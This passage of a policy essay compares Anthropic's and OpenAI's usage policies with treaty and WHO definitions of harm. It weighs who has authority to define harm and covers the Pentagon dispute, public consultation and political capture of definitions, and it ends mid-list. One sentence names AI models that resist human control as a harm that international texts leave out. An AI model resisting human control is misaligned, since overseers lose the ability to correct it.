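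The taxonomy covers so much partly because its headings are general. They also apply to both the developer and its customers. For instance, both companies forbid users to infringe other people's intellectual property, but under the right to property, an assessor could also ask whether the developer copied novels without permission to train the model.

### The WHO on violence, suicide and medical advice

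Several World Health Organization documents could help a company define harms to health, though the WHO has no list of prohibited uses of AI. Its 2002 report on violence sorts violence into harm people do to themselves, to other individuals, and to whole groups through war and other collective action. The report also distinguishes physical, sexual and psychological violence from deprivation or neglect.

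Anthropic's policy may not cover the last type when the victim is an adult. Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to stop visitors noticing that he withholds food from his elderly mother. Anthropic prohibits help with concealing any form of child abuse, but has no equivalent clause for adults. It does prohibit facilitating "any act of violence", and the WHO counts the intentional use of power to deprive someone as violence. If Anthropic adopted that definition, its existing clause would clearly cover this request.

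The WHO's advice on suicide is more practical. In a guide last revised in 2023, the WHO asks journalists not to describe the method, name the location, sensationalise the death or present suicide as a solution. It also asks them to tell readers where to find help, and encourages stories about people who coped with a crisis. Anthropic and OpenAI both prohibit promoting suicide, and Anthropic specifically rules out requests for methods, but neither usage policy mentions locations. A model could follow most of the WHO's advice when a student asks for an essay about a poet who killed herself, because the guide covers how to discuss a suicide as well as what to leave out.

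In January 2024 the WHO published guidance on large AI models in health care. The guidance identifies five broad uses: diagnosis and clinical care, patients investigating their own symptoms, paperwork, medical training, and research. It warns that models can produce false, biased or incomplete statements, and that doctors may overlook errors because they trust the model. It recommends independent audits of widely used models after their release.

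The companies' medical rules mostly concern people who use a model to advise others. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a diagnosis or a change of dose before it reaches someone who might rely on it. OpenAI's 2025 policy prohibited providing tailored medical advice without a licensed professional, whereas its 2026 version prohibits "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. Neither company's rule offers much protection to a woman who asks a chatbot whether her chest pain is indigestion. The WHO's guidance treats this kind of personal use as a category with its own risks. A company could test its models against that category, since forbidding people to ask about their own symptoms would make little sense.

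### Labour, the environment and training data

The companies' policies cover labour only in part. Anthropic requires human review when a model helps decide whom to hire, what to pay or whose shifts to change, and OpenAI has a similar rule for employment. An employer who used Claude to work out which staff were organising a union would break Anthropic's ban on tracking people's associations without consent. But an employer could ask either company's model for a plan to replace 300 call-centre workers without breaking that company's policy. The right to work does not forbid redundancies, so a company need not refuse such a request, though labour standards might still lead it to check whether the plan includes notice, consultation or retraining.

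Neither usage policy has a clause on damage to the environment. Their general bans on illegal activity cover a factory manager who wants to dump solvent in a river, but only if local law prohibits it. The International Criminal Court's statute does address such damage, making it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause widespread, long-term and severe environmental damage clearly out of proportion to the military advantage. In 2022 the UN General Assembly recognised a right to a clean and healthy environment, but the resolution is not binding and sets no limits on what a chatbot may help with. Usage policies don't cover the energy and water that a model consumes, because users don't decide how the developer trains it.

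The policies omit training data for the same reason. Anthropic prohibits users from collecting private information without permission, and OpenAI prohibits unauthorised profiling. These rules bar a user from gathering family photographs from the web to build a face-recognition tool, but they do not govern a developer that gathers the same photographs to train an image generator.

Amnesty International objects to unlawful web scraping, which a usage policy does not cover. A company could address the objection in a privacy policy or an account of its training data, so leaving scraping out of its usage policy does not prove that it ignores the problem. But anyone who judges a company's commitment to human rights by its list of prohibited uses will miss harms that the company causes without any misuse.

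### Harms that international texts lack

Some company categories have no international counterpart because they protect the company's products. Both policies restrict distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the latest change as a clarification of existing restrictions. The new text is much more detailed and covers preparing training tasks, scoring answers and filtering data, even when done by someone who never trains the resulting model.

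OpenAI's safety reason for this rule is that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards. That risk is real, but the rule applies only to models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". A specialised biology model that did not compete with OpenAI could acquire dangerous abilities through distillation without breaking the rule. The wording is better suited to protecting a business than to preventing harm. Anthropic requires permission to train any AI model on its outputs, so its clause would cover the biology model too. International law protects trade secrets, but answers that a company sells to its customers are hardly secret.

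International treaties partly cover sexual content about consenting adults. A 1923 League of Nations treaty requires its members to punish trade in obscene publications, but it does not define "obscene". Later human rights treaties do not treat such content as a harm in itself, though Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states restrict it when necessary to protect public morals. A company that bans erotic chats, as Anthropic does, is therefore making its own choice about what to offer.

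Emotional dependence on a chatbot is a newer concern. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", to its Model Spec. The section discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them rely on the model emotionally. An update in August 2026 added guidance on how models should relate to teenagers. The closest WHO category is gaming disorder, in which a person loses control over gaming and continues despite serious harm, normally for at least a year. Doctors use that definition to diagnose people who are already ill, whereas OpenAI needs a rule for a single reply, such as what to write to a lonely user who calls the chatbot his only friend. The WHO's category could help researchers measure the harm, but it doesn't include guidance on how a model should answer.

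International categories also leave out models that resist human control. Governments have begun to discuss that problem, but they have given much less attention to cruelty toward models. Anthropic prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models", in the same list as bullying and the promotion of animal cruelty. Human rights treaties protect human beings, and there is no general treaty even against cruelty to animals, though few people doubt that animals can suffer. A company that wants to protect its models from cruelty will have to write its own rule.

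## Who has the authority to define harm

When a company writes a rule that no treaty contains, such as Anthropic's ban on cruelty to models, users may fairly ask what gives it the right. People ask this less often about treaty definitions, but they could. Political theorists usually rest the right to make rules on some mix of three grounds:

- Consent: the people whom a rule binds have agreed to it, or to the body that made it.
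- Fair procedure: the rule-maker hears the people affected, gives reasons and lets someone else review its decisions.
- Good results: the rule prevents more harm than it causes, and does this better than the alternatives would.

The rule-makers with the most expertise may not have the most public consent. A panel of virologists might write the best rule on bird flu experiments although nobody voted for them, while voters in a referendum could widely support a rule that stops useful vaccine research. The scores below are rough judgements.

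| Who defines the harm | Consent | Fair procedure | Good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, by treaty | High for states that join, low for users | Medium: open negotiation, but only governments vote | Medium: courts have tested the older definitions, though seldom on AI |
| UN agencies | Medium: members accept the agency, not always each text | Medium: experts draft and governments approve | High in an agency's own field, unknown for models |
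| Companies | Low: users must accept the terms to get the product | Low: the same staff write, apply and review the rules | Medium: good evidence of misuse, little proof that the rules reduce it |
| National governments | High for voters in a democracy, none for people abroad | High for a law that a parliament debates, low for an official's demand | Mixed: they can enforce rules, but some ban criticism of rulers |
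| Public consultation | Medium: a small sample speaks for everyone else | Medium: ordinary people take part, but the company sets the questions | Low so far, for lack of evidence |

A treaty's definition of harm loses most of the authority it gets from consent when a company copies it into a usage policy, because it then applies to users who were never asked to agree to it. The definition still benefits from the procedure that produced it and from any experience courts have had in applying it.

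The grounds for authority also matter more for some harms than others. Hardly anyone cares who consented to a ban on recipes for nerve agents, so long as the ban works. But people disagree about what a good result would be on hate speech or political persuasion. A company can't settle that disagreement by pointing to results, so it needs a procedure that the losing side can accept.

### How universal the treaties are

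The Convention on the Rights of the Child, with 196 parties, comes closest to the universality that supporters often claim for human rights standards. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified it. But the US did ratify the convention's 2000 protocol on child sexual abuse material, so it has accepted the part of the system that AI companies need most.

The ICCPR has 174 parties. China, which has about a sixth of the world's people, is not among them, and Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have not even signed. If a company calls the covenant's rules on speech universal, several governments in its own markets would reject that claim.

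States can also join a treaty without accepting all of it. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it entered a reservation to Article 20 and declared that the main articles would not take effect in American courts without further legislation. Britain, Australia and New Zealand reserved the right to pass no new laws under Article 20. An American company that takes its hate-speech definition from Article 20(2) is therefore using a clause its own government declined to carry out. The company is free to do so because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, but it can't claim that the United States consented to that definition.

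A government's consent may also reveal little about what its people want. North Korea is a party to the covenant.

Another complaint is that many peoples had no say in the early texts. The UN had 58 members when it adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. Only four were African, and one of them, South Africa, abstained. Colonial powers still ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, and they voted while the people they ruled could not. The complaint is strong against the Declaration but weaker against the covenant. By 1966 the UN had about 120 members, many of them former colonies, and the General Assembly adopted the covenant without a vote against it. Its first article proclaims the right of peoples to self-determination. Former colonies that later joined the 1948 Genocide Convention consented to it, though they had to accept the text as already written.

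In *Critically Embracing Human Rights Frameworks in AI*, Gray is less concerned with the treaties' origins than with who speaks for them now. Gray points out that professionals with access to political institutions tend to become the only representatives of human rights, and asks whose knowledge they leave out. Gray would keep human rights, whose history is not solely European, and have people use them to challenge authority, including states' authority to deploy biometric surveillance. On this view, a company that hires a human rights lawyer to check its hate-speech rule has still not heard from anyone the rule affects. It would do better to give Rohingya or Dalit users a way to contest the rule.

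### The United States, the WHO and the UN's AI bodies

The US government has turned away from several institutions whose harm categories AI companies might borrow. In *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced on 22 January that the country had left the World Health Organization. It blamed the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and the political influence of its member states.

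The WHO does not agree that the United States has left. Its constitution has no procedure for leaving, but the US joined in 1948 on condition that it could withdraw with a year's notice if it had paid what it owed. The US still owes about $280 million for 2024 and 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026). In May 2026 a committee of member states agreed to suspend American voting rights from May 2027 unless the US pays. The US missed the assembly for the first time that year, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*.

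The US withdrawal from the WHO does not affect the WHO texts that a company could borrow today. The US was a member when the World Health Assembly adopted ICD-11 in 2019 and when the WHO last revised its advice to journalists on suicide. Its absence matters more for definitions that the WHO has yet to write, such as one for emotional dependence on chatbots. The WHO would have to write them with a smaller budget and without the government that oversees most of the companies concerned.

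Countries have also disagreed over the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the result shows broad support for the panel but does not show that the rest of the world was united against the United States.

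The American representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments, a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also listed human rights among the "core missions" to which the UN should return, so her objection to the new AI bodies does not obviously extend to the older human rights treaties. The objection also applies rather poorly to the panel. United Nations (2026) describes members who serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence, and the panel's preliminary report in July was meant to inform governments' decisions, not make them.

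AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that the White House technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, has since rejected global governance of AI altogether. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US was the only country to push back against the Dialogue and that it stayed away from the launch, while China strongly supported a global framework. Microsoft and Meta still took part in the launch, so companies can evidently work with UN bodies that their government opposes. It is less clear whether they can also refuse that government something it wants.

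### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Many people believe that elected governments, not companies, should decide what AI may be used for. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, severely tested that view in 2026 by demanding that Anthropic drop two of its restrictions.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department used Claude under a looser policy than the public one. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the department did with the model.

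In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, he objected to the law itself, which predates what AI can do. For instance, an agency might lawfully buy millions of people's location records and have a model profile each person.

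On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it did not, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger national security, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

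Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March. If the department was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what procurement law allowed. She also noted that the department had kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic after calling it a threat. Nobody disputed that the department could choose another supplier.

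The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under the other law, a 2018 supply chain act. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the 2–1 ruling of 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that the act covers any supplier that can manipulate a product to deny its function, and that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped each new version through training. The majority also found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation.

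Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the act as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to obey or be labelled a threat.

The designation under the 2018 act remains in force. It bars the military and its contractors from using Claude (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the judges will probably agree, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).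 The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

Katsas, quoted by Stanciuc, made the democratic argument that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. This argument has considerable merit, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company that could veto military operations would hold a power that nobody gave it.

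But Hegseth's demand was not a law. Congress had not debated whether AI should run weapons or profile the population, and no statute required Anthropic to sell its model for either use. The phrase "all lawful uses" lets the department decide wherever Congress has set no limits, even though it appears to leave the limits to Congress. The people most exposed to autonomous weapons will also often be foreigners, who cannot vote in American elections. The dispute supports letting a government decide what to buy and a legislature decide what companies must not sell. It gives much less support to letting an official replace a supplier's harm categories with his own.

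Taking its harm categories from an intergovernmental institution would probably not have protected Anthropic. The company could have based its surveillance limit on the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the United States has ratified. That might have strengthened its case with the public, and the limit would also have had to protect people other than Americans. But the supplier's reasons are irrelevant on the majority's reading of the 2018 act. Anthropic had no treaty on autonomous weapons to cite, although states have discussed one at the UN for more than a decade. Khan's argument that human rights standards help companies resist governments therefore seems weakest where the government is also a major customer.

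### Exceptions for government customers

OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships largely accept the democratic argument. OpenAI writes that accountable democratic institutions, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI, and notes that it is not elected. OpenAI told Amnesty International that its Pentagon agreement excludes certain uses. The principles rule out much the same uses for every partner, and also rule out using AI to evade legal obligations or oversight.

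The details make these limits more flexible than they sound. The surveillance clause concerns "unauthorized or unconstrained" collection and monitoring, so it might not apply to a programme that a law authorised and limited in some way. Like OpenAI's red line, it does not protect people abroad, though it does cover foreigners inside the country. OpenAI requires "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but a person need not approve every action if people set conditions such as the type of target, the area and the duration. A commander could perhaps send drones to attack any tank in one valley for two hours. Anthropic's refusal to support lethal autonomous warfare probably ruled that out.

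OpenAI expects its decisions to build up into a body of "case law", as in a common law system. But courts hear both sides and usually publish their reasons, whereas OpenAI promises to share its precedents within the company, so far as law and security allow. Outsiders therefore could not check whether the company had treated two governments alike.

Anthropic's clause on government contracts lets it tailor its restrictions to a customer's "public mission and legal authorities". For example, its public policy forbids breaking into other people's computer systems, but the version in the Pentagon's contract allowed offensive cyber operations. A sensible reason for the difference is that states may lawfully do some things that private people may not, such as spying on a foreign army. But the clause does not oblige Anthropic to disclose which restrictions it has lifted.

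International law has a better procedure for exceptions. Under Article 4 of the covenant, a state that suspends some rights in an emergency must tell the other parties which ones and why, and it may never suspend certain rights. An AI company could copy this procedure without copying any definition of harm. It would publish a notice for each government exception, naming the clause it had relaxed and the reason, without operational details. It would also list the clauses it will not relax for anyone.

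### Asking the public

A company could also consult the people its rules affect. The best-known attempt is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran in 2023. About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative, voted online on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own. The organisers turned statements that won support across groups with different opinions into a constitution.

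About half of the public's document overlapped with Anthropic's own. It put more weight than Anthropic's on balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities. The organisers left out statements on which the two sides could not agree, such as whether the model should put the common good above individual liberty.

Anthropic then trained two small models by the same method, one on each document. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories, including disability, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. People who compared the two found them about equally helpful and harmless. This is evidence that public input can change a model without making it less useful. Anthropic also used one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, for Claude 3 in 2024.

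The company still kept a great deal of control. Staff removed statements they considered irrelevant, merged duplicates and reworded the rest for training. The sample was also entirely American and small for measuring minority opinion. A representative group of 1,000 American adults would include only about ten Muslims, too few to show what Muslims think of a rule on anti-Muslim pamphlets. Requiring agreement between opinion groups gives some protection against majority rule, but those groups are based on how people voted on the statements, so a religious minority may be scattered among them.

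OpenAI tried a more international version and published the results in August 2025. More than 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions, and OpenAI compared their rankings with what its Model Spec would favour. The two mostly agreed. OpenAI drafted changes to the Model Spec based on the disagreements and adopted some of them. It rejected others, including a proposal to let its models write political content tailored to particular audiences, which it feared could lead to large-scale targeting. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not train a separate model to measure the effect of the changes.

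That rejection may well have been right, but it also shows that the public has only an advisory role in these exercises. A company could go further by committing in advance to adopt any change that passes a stated threshold, or to publish its reasons for refusing. This would suit questions of taste and product design, such as whether adults may have erotic chats. It would suit biological weapons much less well, because a random sample of the public has no way of knowing how much a model helps someone make them.

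## Political capture of international and company definitions

Political capture means shaping a definition of harm to serve a government, a bloc or an industry instead of the people it ought to protect. It can happen even when a body has every right to define the harm. Critics mostly raise this problem about the UN, where governments that jail journalists help decide what counts as incitement. AI companies face it too, because they sell to governments, need permission from some of them to operate, and lose money when a rule excludes a large customer.

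Capture is hard to prove because governments and companies seldom admit to it, and a narrow vote or a deleted rule may reflect an honest change of mind. The best evidence is usually a definition that clearly helps whoever pushed for it and has a weak public justification. It also matters how long a bad definition lasts and who manages to change it.

### The Security Council's list and the terrorism database

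In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which runs a shared database for finding terrorist images and videos. The database stores hashes, which are strings of numbers calculated from the images and videos, and not the files themselves. Similar files produce similar hashes, so a member can find copies of something another member has removed without receiving user data. Each member then decides under its own rules whether to delete the copies.

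GIFCT's members needed a common definition of terrorist content, but states had never agreed on a definition of terrorism. According to GIFCT (2021), the members agreed to limit the database to material from terrorist organisations on the UN Security Council's Consolidated Sanctions List.

The UN Security Council adds a person or group to its ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions list when a UN member proposes it and none of the fifteen states on the Council's committee objects. One state can therefore block a name, and it doesn't have to explain why in public. For years China kept Masood Azhar, the founder of the Pakistani militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, off the list, although the group had been on it since 2001. China, a close ally of Pakistan, dropped its objection in May 2019.

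Removing a name from a sanctions list can be political as well. An independent Ombudsperson reviews requests from people on the ISIL and Al-Qaida list, and a recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless the whole committee rejects it or a member refers the case to the Security Council. The UN Security Council's *United Nations Security Council Consolidated List* (2026) directs people on other sanctions lists to a separate procedure. It also covers much more than terrorism, and its first entry is a commander in Sudan's Rapid Support Forces.

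Syria's president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, remained on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for his first nine months in office. The Council removed him in November 2025, days before he visited the White House. Until then, a company that barred praise for anyone on the list would have had to treat a flattering profile of him as support for terrorism.

The list's omissions were a larger problem for the database. Nearly all the hashes concerned al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State and other groups the UN had listed. Members could not add the 1,518-page document that Anders Breivik released before he killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, or the tract that Patrick Crusius posted before he killed 23 in El Paso in 2019. This was partly because of the UN list and partly because the database accepted images and videos but not PDFs.

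GNET (2021), a research network on extremism and technology, also noted that the Security Council's 2004 description of terrorism concerns people who have already committed a crime, so it leaves out groups that promote violence but have not yet acted.

The UN Security Council created the list in 1999 to put pressure on the Taliban, who were sheltering Osama bin Laden, and there is little sign that any government designed it to protect white supremacists. When the companies adopted the names on the list, they also adopted the Council's priorities. BSR assessed GIFCT's effects on human rights and found that many of the people it consulted thought the narrow scope reflected discrimination in counterterrorism. The harm probably fell mostly on Muslims, because a database full of Islamist propaganda is more likely to falsely match Arabic news footage than a far-right video.

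The first correction came after a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. GIFCT then allowed members to add an attacker's footage to the database if it showed a murder or attempted murder in a real attack and was spreading on their platforms. It used this procedure for shootings in Halle, Germany, and Glendale, Arizona. By July 2021 the database covered about 320,000 distinct photos and videos, of which 93.3% still came from UN-listed groups and 6.7% from the three attacks.

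In 2021 GIFCT commissioned proposals from outside experts and decided to add attackers' manifestos, publications that carry a terrorist group's branding, and links to terrorist content to its hash-sharing database. Under the resulting criteria in GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), a hash can qualify through the UN list, an attack that triggers the emergency procedure, or the type of content. GIFCT says widening the criteria helps address an "Islamist extremist-bias" in counterterrorism generally. According to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT planned further changes for 2025 after another review.

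The companies did not need the Security Council's permission to make these changes. They kept the list as one source and added others, but they took about four years to cover manifestos and did so only after a massacre.

### Defamation of religions

In 1999 Pakistan proposed a UN resolution on the "defamation of Islam" on behalf of what is now the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), a bloc of mostly Muslim states. Other states objected to protecting a single faith, so the Commission on Human Rights adopted a text on the "defamation of religions" instead. The Commission and its successor, the Human Rights Council, passed similar resolutions almost every year until 2010, and the General Assembly began passing its own in 2005.

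The sponsors were concerned about discrimination against Muslims, which grew in many countries after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and included hostile portrayals of Islam. But a ban on defaming a religion would protect the reputation of a belief, while human rights law protects people. Someone would also have to decide what insults a religion, and the sponsors included governments that punish blasphemy. In Pakistan, for example, it is a crime for a member of the Ahmadi minority to call himself a Muslim. A ban on defaming Islam could have given the government another reason to prosecute him.

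Support gradually fell. The General Assembly passed the 2006 resolution by 111 votes to 54, but the 2010 one by only 79 to 67, with 40 abstentions. Rights groups lobbied states in Latin America and Africa to stop voting in favour. In early 2011, gunmen in Pakistan killed the provincial governor Salman Taseer and the minorities minister Shahbaz Bhatti, who had both criticised the country's blasphemy law.

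That March the OIC dropped the phrase, and the Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 16/18 without a vote. The resolution concerns intolerance and violence against "persons based on religion or belief". It calls for criminal penalties only for incitement to imminent violence and otherwise recommends measures such as education and dialogue. In July the Human Rights Committee stated in General Comment No. 34 that blasphemy laws are generally incompatible with the ICCPR.

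Distinguishing treaties from soft law helps protect against capture. In 2006, a company that treated UN majorities as authoritative might have told a chatbot to refuse satire about a prophet, because UN resolutions condemned "defamation of religions". Those resolutions did not amend the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so a company that had borrowed from the covenant would have had no reason to change its policy.

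The dispute has not ended. In July 2023, after people burned copies of the Quran in Sweden, the Human Rights Council voted 28 to 12 to condemn such acts and urge states to prosecute religious hatred that amounts to incitement. The resolution stayed much closer to Article 20(2) than the earlier ones, but it still left states to argue about whether burning a book counts as incitement.

### The UN Cybercrime Convention

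Russia led the push for the UN Cybercrime Convention. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* traces the convention to a draft that Russia presented in July 2016 at a conference under the auspices of the FSB, its security service. Russia had refused to sign the Budapest Convention and wanted a global treaty to replace it. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations, so fewer than half of the UN's members voted in favour.

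Russia, China, Iran and India asked for the U.N. Convention against Cybercrime to cover many extra offences, including speech that governments consider to promote extremism or threaten national security. A coalition of democracies kept these offences out, according to Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime*, and the final text draws heavily on the Budapest Convention. Iran tried and failed to delete the remaining human rights safeguards on the last day of negotiations.

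Rights groups and technology companies still opposed the result, mostly because of the powers it gives police. States can use the convention to share electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Insulting the king of Thailand carries up to 15 years, so Thailand could ask another country for evidence against a critic. Under Article 6, nothing in the convention permits the suppression of human rights, and a state can refuse a request that discriminates on political grounds. But a government that also jails its critics may not want to refuse. CEPA reports that more than 40 governments in the Freedom Online Coalition warned during the negotiations that states could misuse the treaty for repression at home and abroad.

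An AI company that borrowed the convention's definitions of hacking or fraud would not acquire these police powers. Its objection should be to the definitions themselves, and two of them are weaker than a company needs. The text appears in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025):

- Article 14, on child sexual abuse material, lets each state leave out written and audio material as well as pictures of children who do not exist.
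- Article 16 covers sharing an intimate image of an adult without consent, but defines the image as a "visual recording" that was private when somebody made it. A fake nude that an image model produces from a woman's holiday photograph records nothing private, so it probably falls outside the article.

Neither gap looks like capture. They are what states could agree on, and a company can simply go further.

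The UN Cybercrime Convention is not yet in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatures on 4 December 2026 but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. The United States has not signed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists the three states that have ratified it as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. Qatar has refused to be bound by the articles that an AI company would find most useful, Articles 14, 15 and 16, which cover child abuse material, grooming and intimate images, because it considers them contrary to Islamic law and its own values.

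Some states have also proposed the rejected speech offences again, for a supplementary protocol that states will meet to consider in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the proposals. Russia wants to add extremism, public disorder, offences involving historical content, and a general clause for other harmful acts. China wants to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI, and suggests that firms providing technical support could be liable if they should have known about it. The EU has asked for evidence of a gap before any offences are added, and for any new offences to be narrow. Britain, Norway and New Zealand have also urged restraint. States have still not agreed on how far civil society groups may take part in meetings about the convention.

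### Cannabis and gaming disorder

Technical definitions also come under political pressure. The WHO's expert committee on drugs reviews the evidence on a substance and recommends how strictly to control it, but the 53 member states of the UN's Commission on Narcotic Drugs decide.

In January 2019 the WHO sent the Commission eight recommendations on cannabis. The most prominent was to remove it from Schedule IV of the 1961 drugs treaty, which lists the most dangerous substances, including heroin. According to Health Policy Watch, the committee had found that cannabis was not particularly likely to cause ill effects like those of other drugs on that list, and that some preparations had therapeutic potential. It recommended keeping cannabis in Schedule I, which still requires strict control.

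The Commission postponed the vote twice, held meetings with more than 600 experts, and finally voted on 2 December 2020. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2021) records how every state voted:

| Recommendation | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove cannabis from Schedule IV | 27 | 25 | 1 |
| Move dronabinol, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis, to the 1961 treaty | 23 | 28 | 2 |
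| Remove extracts and tinctures from Schedule I | 24 | 27 | 2 |
| Exempt products that are mostly cannabidiol (CBD) and contain very little of the psychoactive compound | 6 | 43 | 4 |

If one supporter had voted the other way, the first vote would have been tied, and cannabis would probably have stayed on the list with heroin despite the same expert evidence. UNODC's *CND votes on recommendations for cannabis and cannabis-related substances* (2020) confirms that the Commission accepted none of the other recommendations.

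India, Jamaica and Thailand supported the first change and opposed the one on extracts, while Chile did the reverse, so states were not just voting in fixed blocs. Britain, Germany and the United States supported the first change but opposed the CBD exemption, which suggests that many states objected to that particular proposal. It is therefore too simple to conclude that states put politics ahead of science. Still, a company that wanted to know how dangerous cannabis is should have relied on the committee's assessment rather than the schedule.

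The WHO held annual expert meetings on gaming disorder from 2014, with 66 experts from 25 countries under conflict-of-interest rules, according to *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025). Games companies opposed the diagnosis, and their trade groups met WHO officials in Geneva in December 2018. The World Health Assembly nevertheless adopted it in May 2019. The same day, the Entertainment Software Association asked member states to reconsider, arguing that the evidence was too weak (*Global Video Game Industry Calls Upon World Health Organization*, 2019).

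Some governments appear to have pressed the WHO to include gaming disorder in ICD-11. A senior WHO official working on the revision wrote in a 2016 email, reported by Chivers (2021), that the organisation was under "enormous pressure, especially from Asian countries" to include it. When Chivers asked about the email, the WHO declined to comment at short notice. Several East Asian governments were worried about young people who played games and withdrew from society.

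The email does not show that pressure decided the outcome. In *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* (Humphreys, 2019), the WHO's Vladimir Poznyak defended the decision by citing the experts' conclusions and the growing demand for treatment. One Japanese clinic had 241 patients whose main addiction was gaming. But the science remains disputed. Musetti and colleagues cite a study in which the diagnosis changed within a year for 60.4% of the people who received it. A critic interviewed by *The Psychologist* had read the WHO's evidence reviews and could not trace how they led to the decision.

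The WHO's experts thus resisted a wealthy industry, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they also resisted governments. If the WHO ever defines emotional dependence on chatbots, AI companies will be in the same position as the games companies and would have good reason to argue for a high threshold, even if they planned to adopt the definition.

### Pledges that OpenAI and Google removed

Companies can weaken their own definitions without persuading anyone else. On 10 January 2024 OpenAI rewrote its usage policy and deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses, but kept bans on developing weapons and on harming people. A spokesperson said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember. OpenAI later added that the old ban had left it unclear whether some useful security work was allowed, such as a project with the Pentagon's research agency to protect open-source software.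 In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

The explanation is plausible, since a complete ban would have covered defensive work that few people oppose. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* also found that the 2024 policy was generally simpler than the 2023 one, for instance on computer security. But OpenAI did not need to delete the whole ban for this reason, because it could have added an exception for defensive work.

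Google's change is more striking because the deleted categories partly came from international law. In 2018 thousands of its employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed four applications it would not pursue:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
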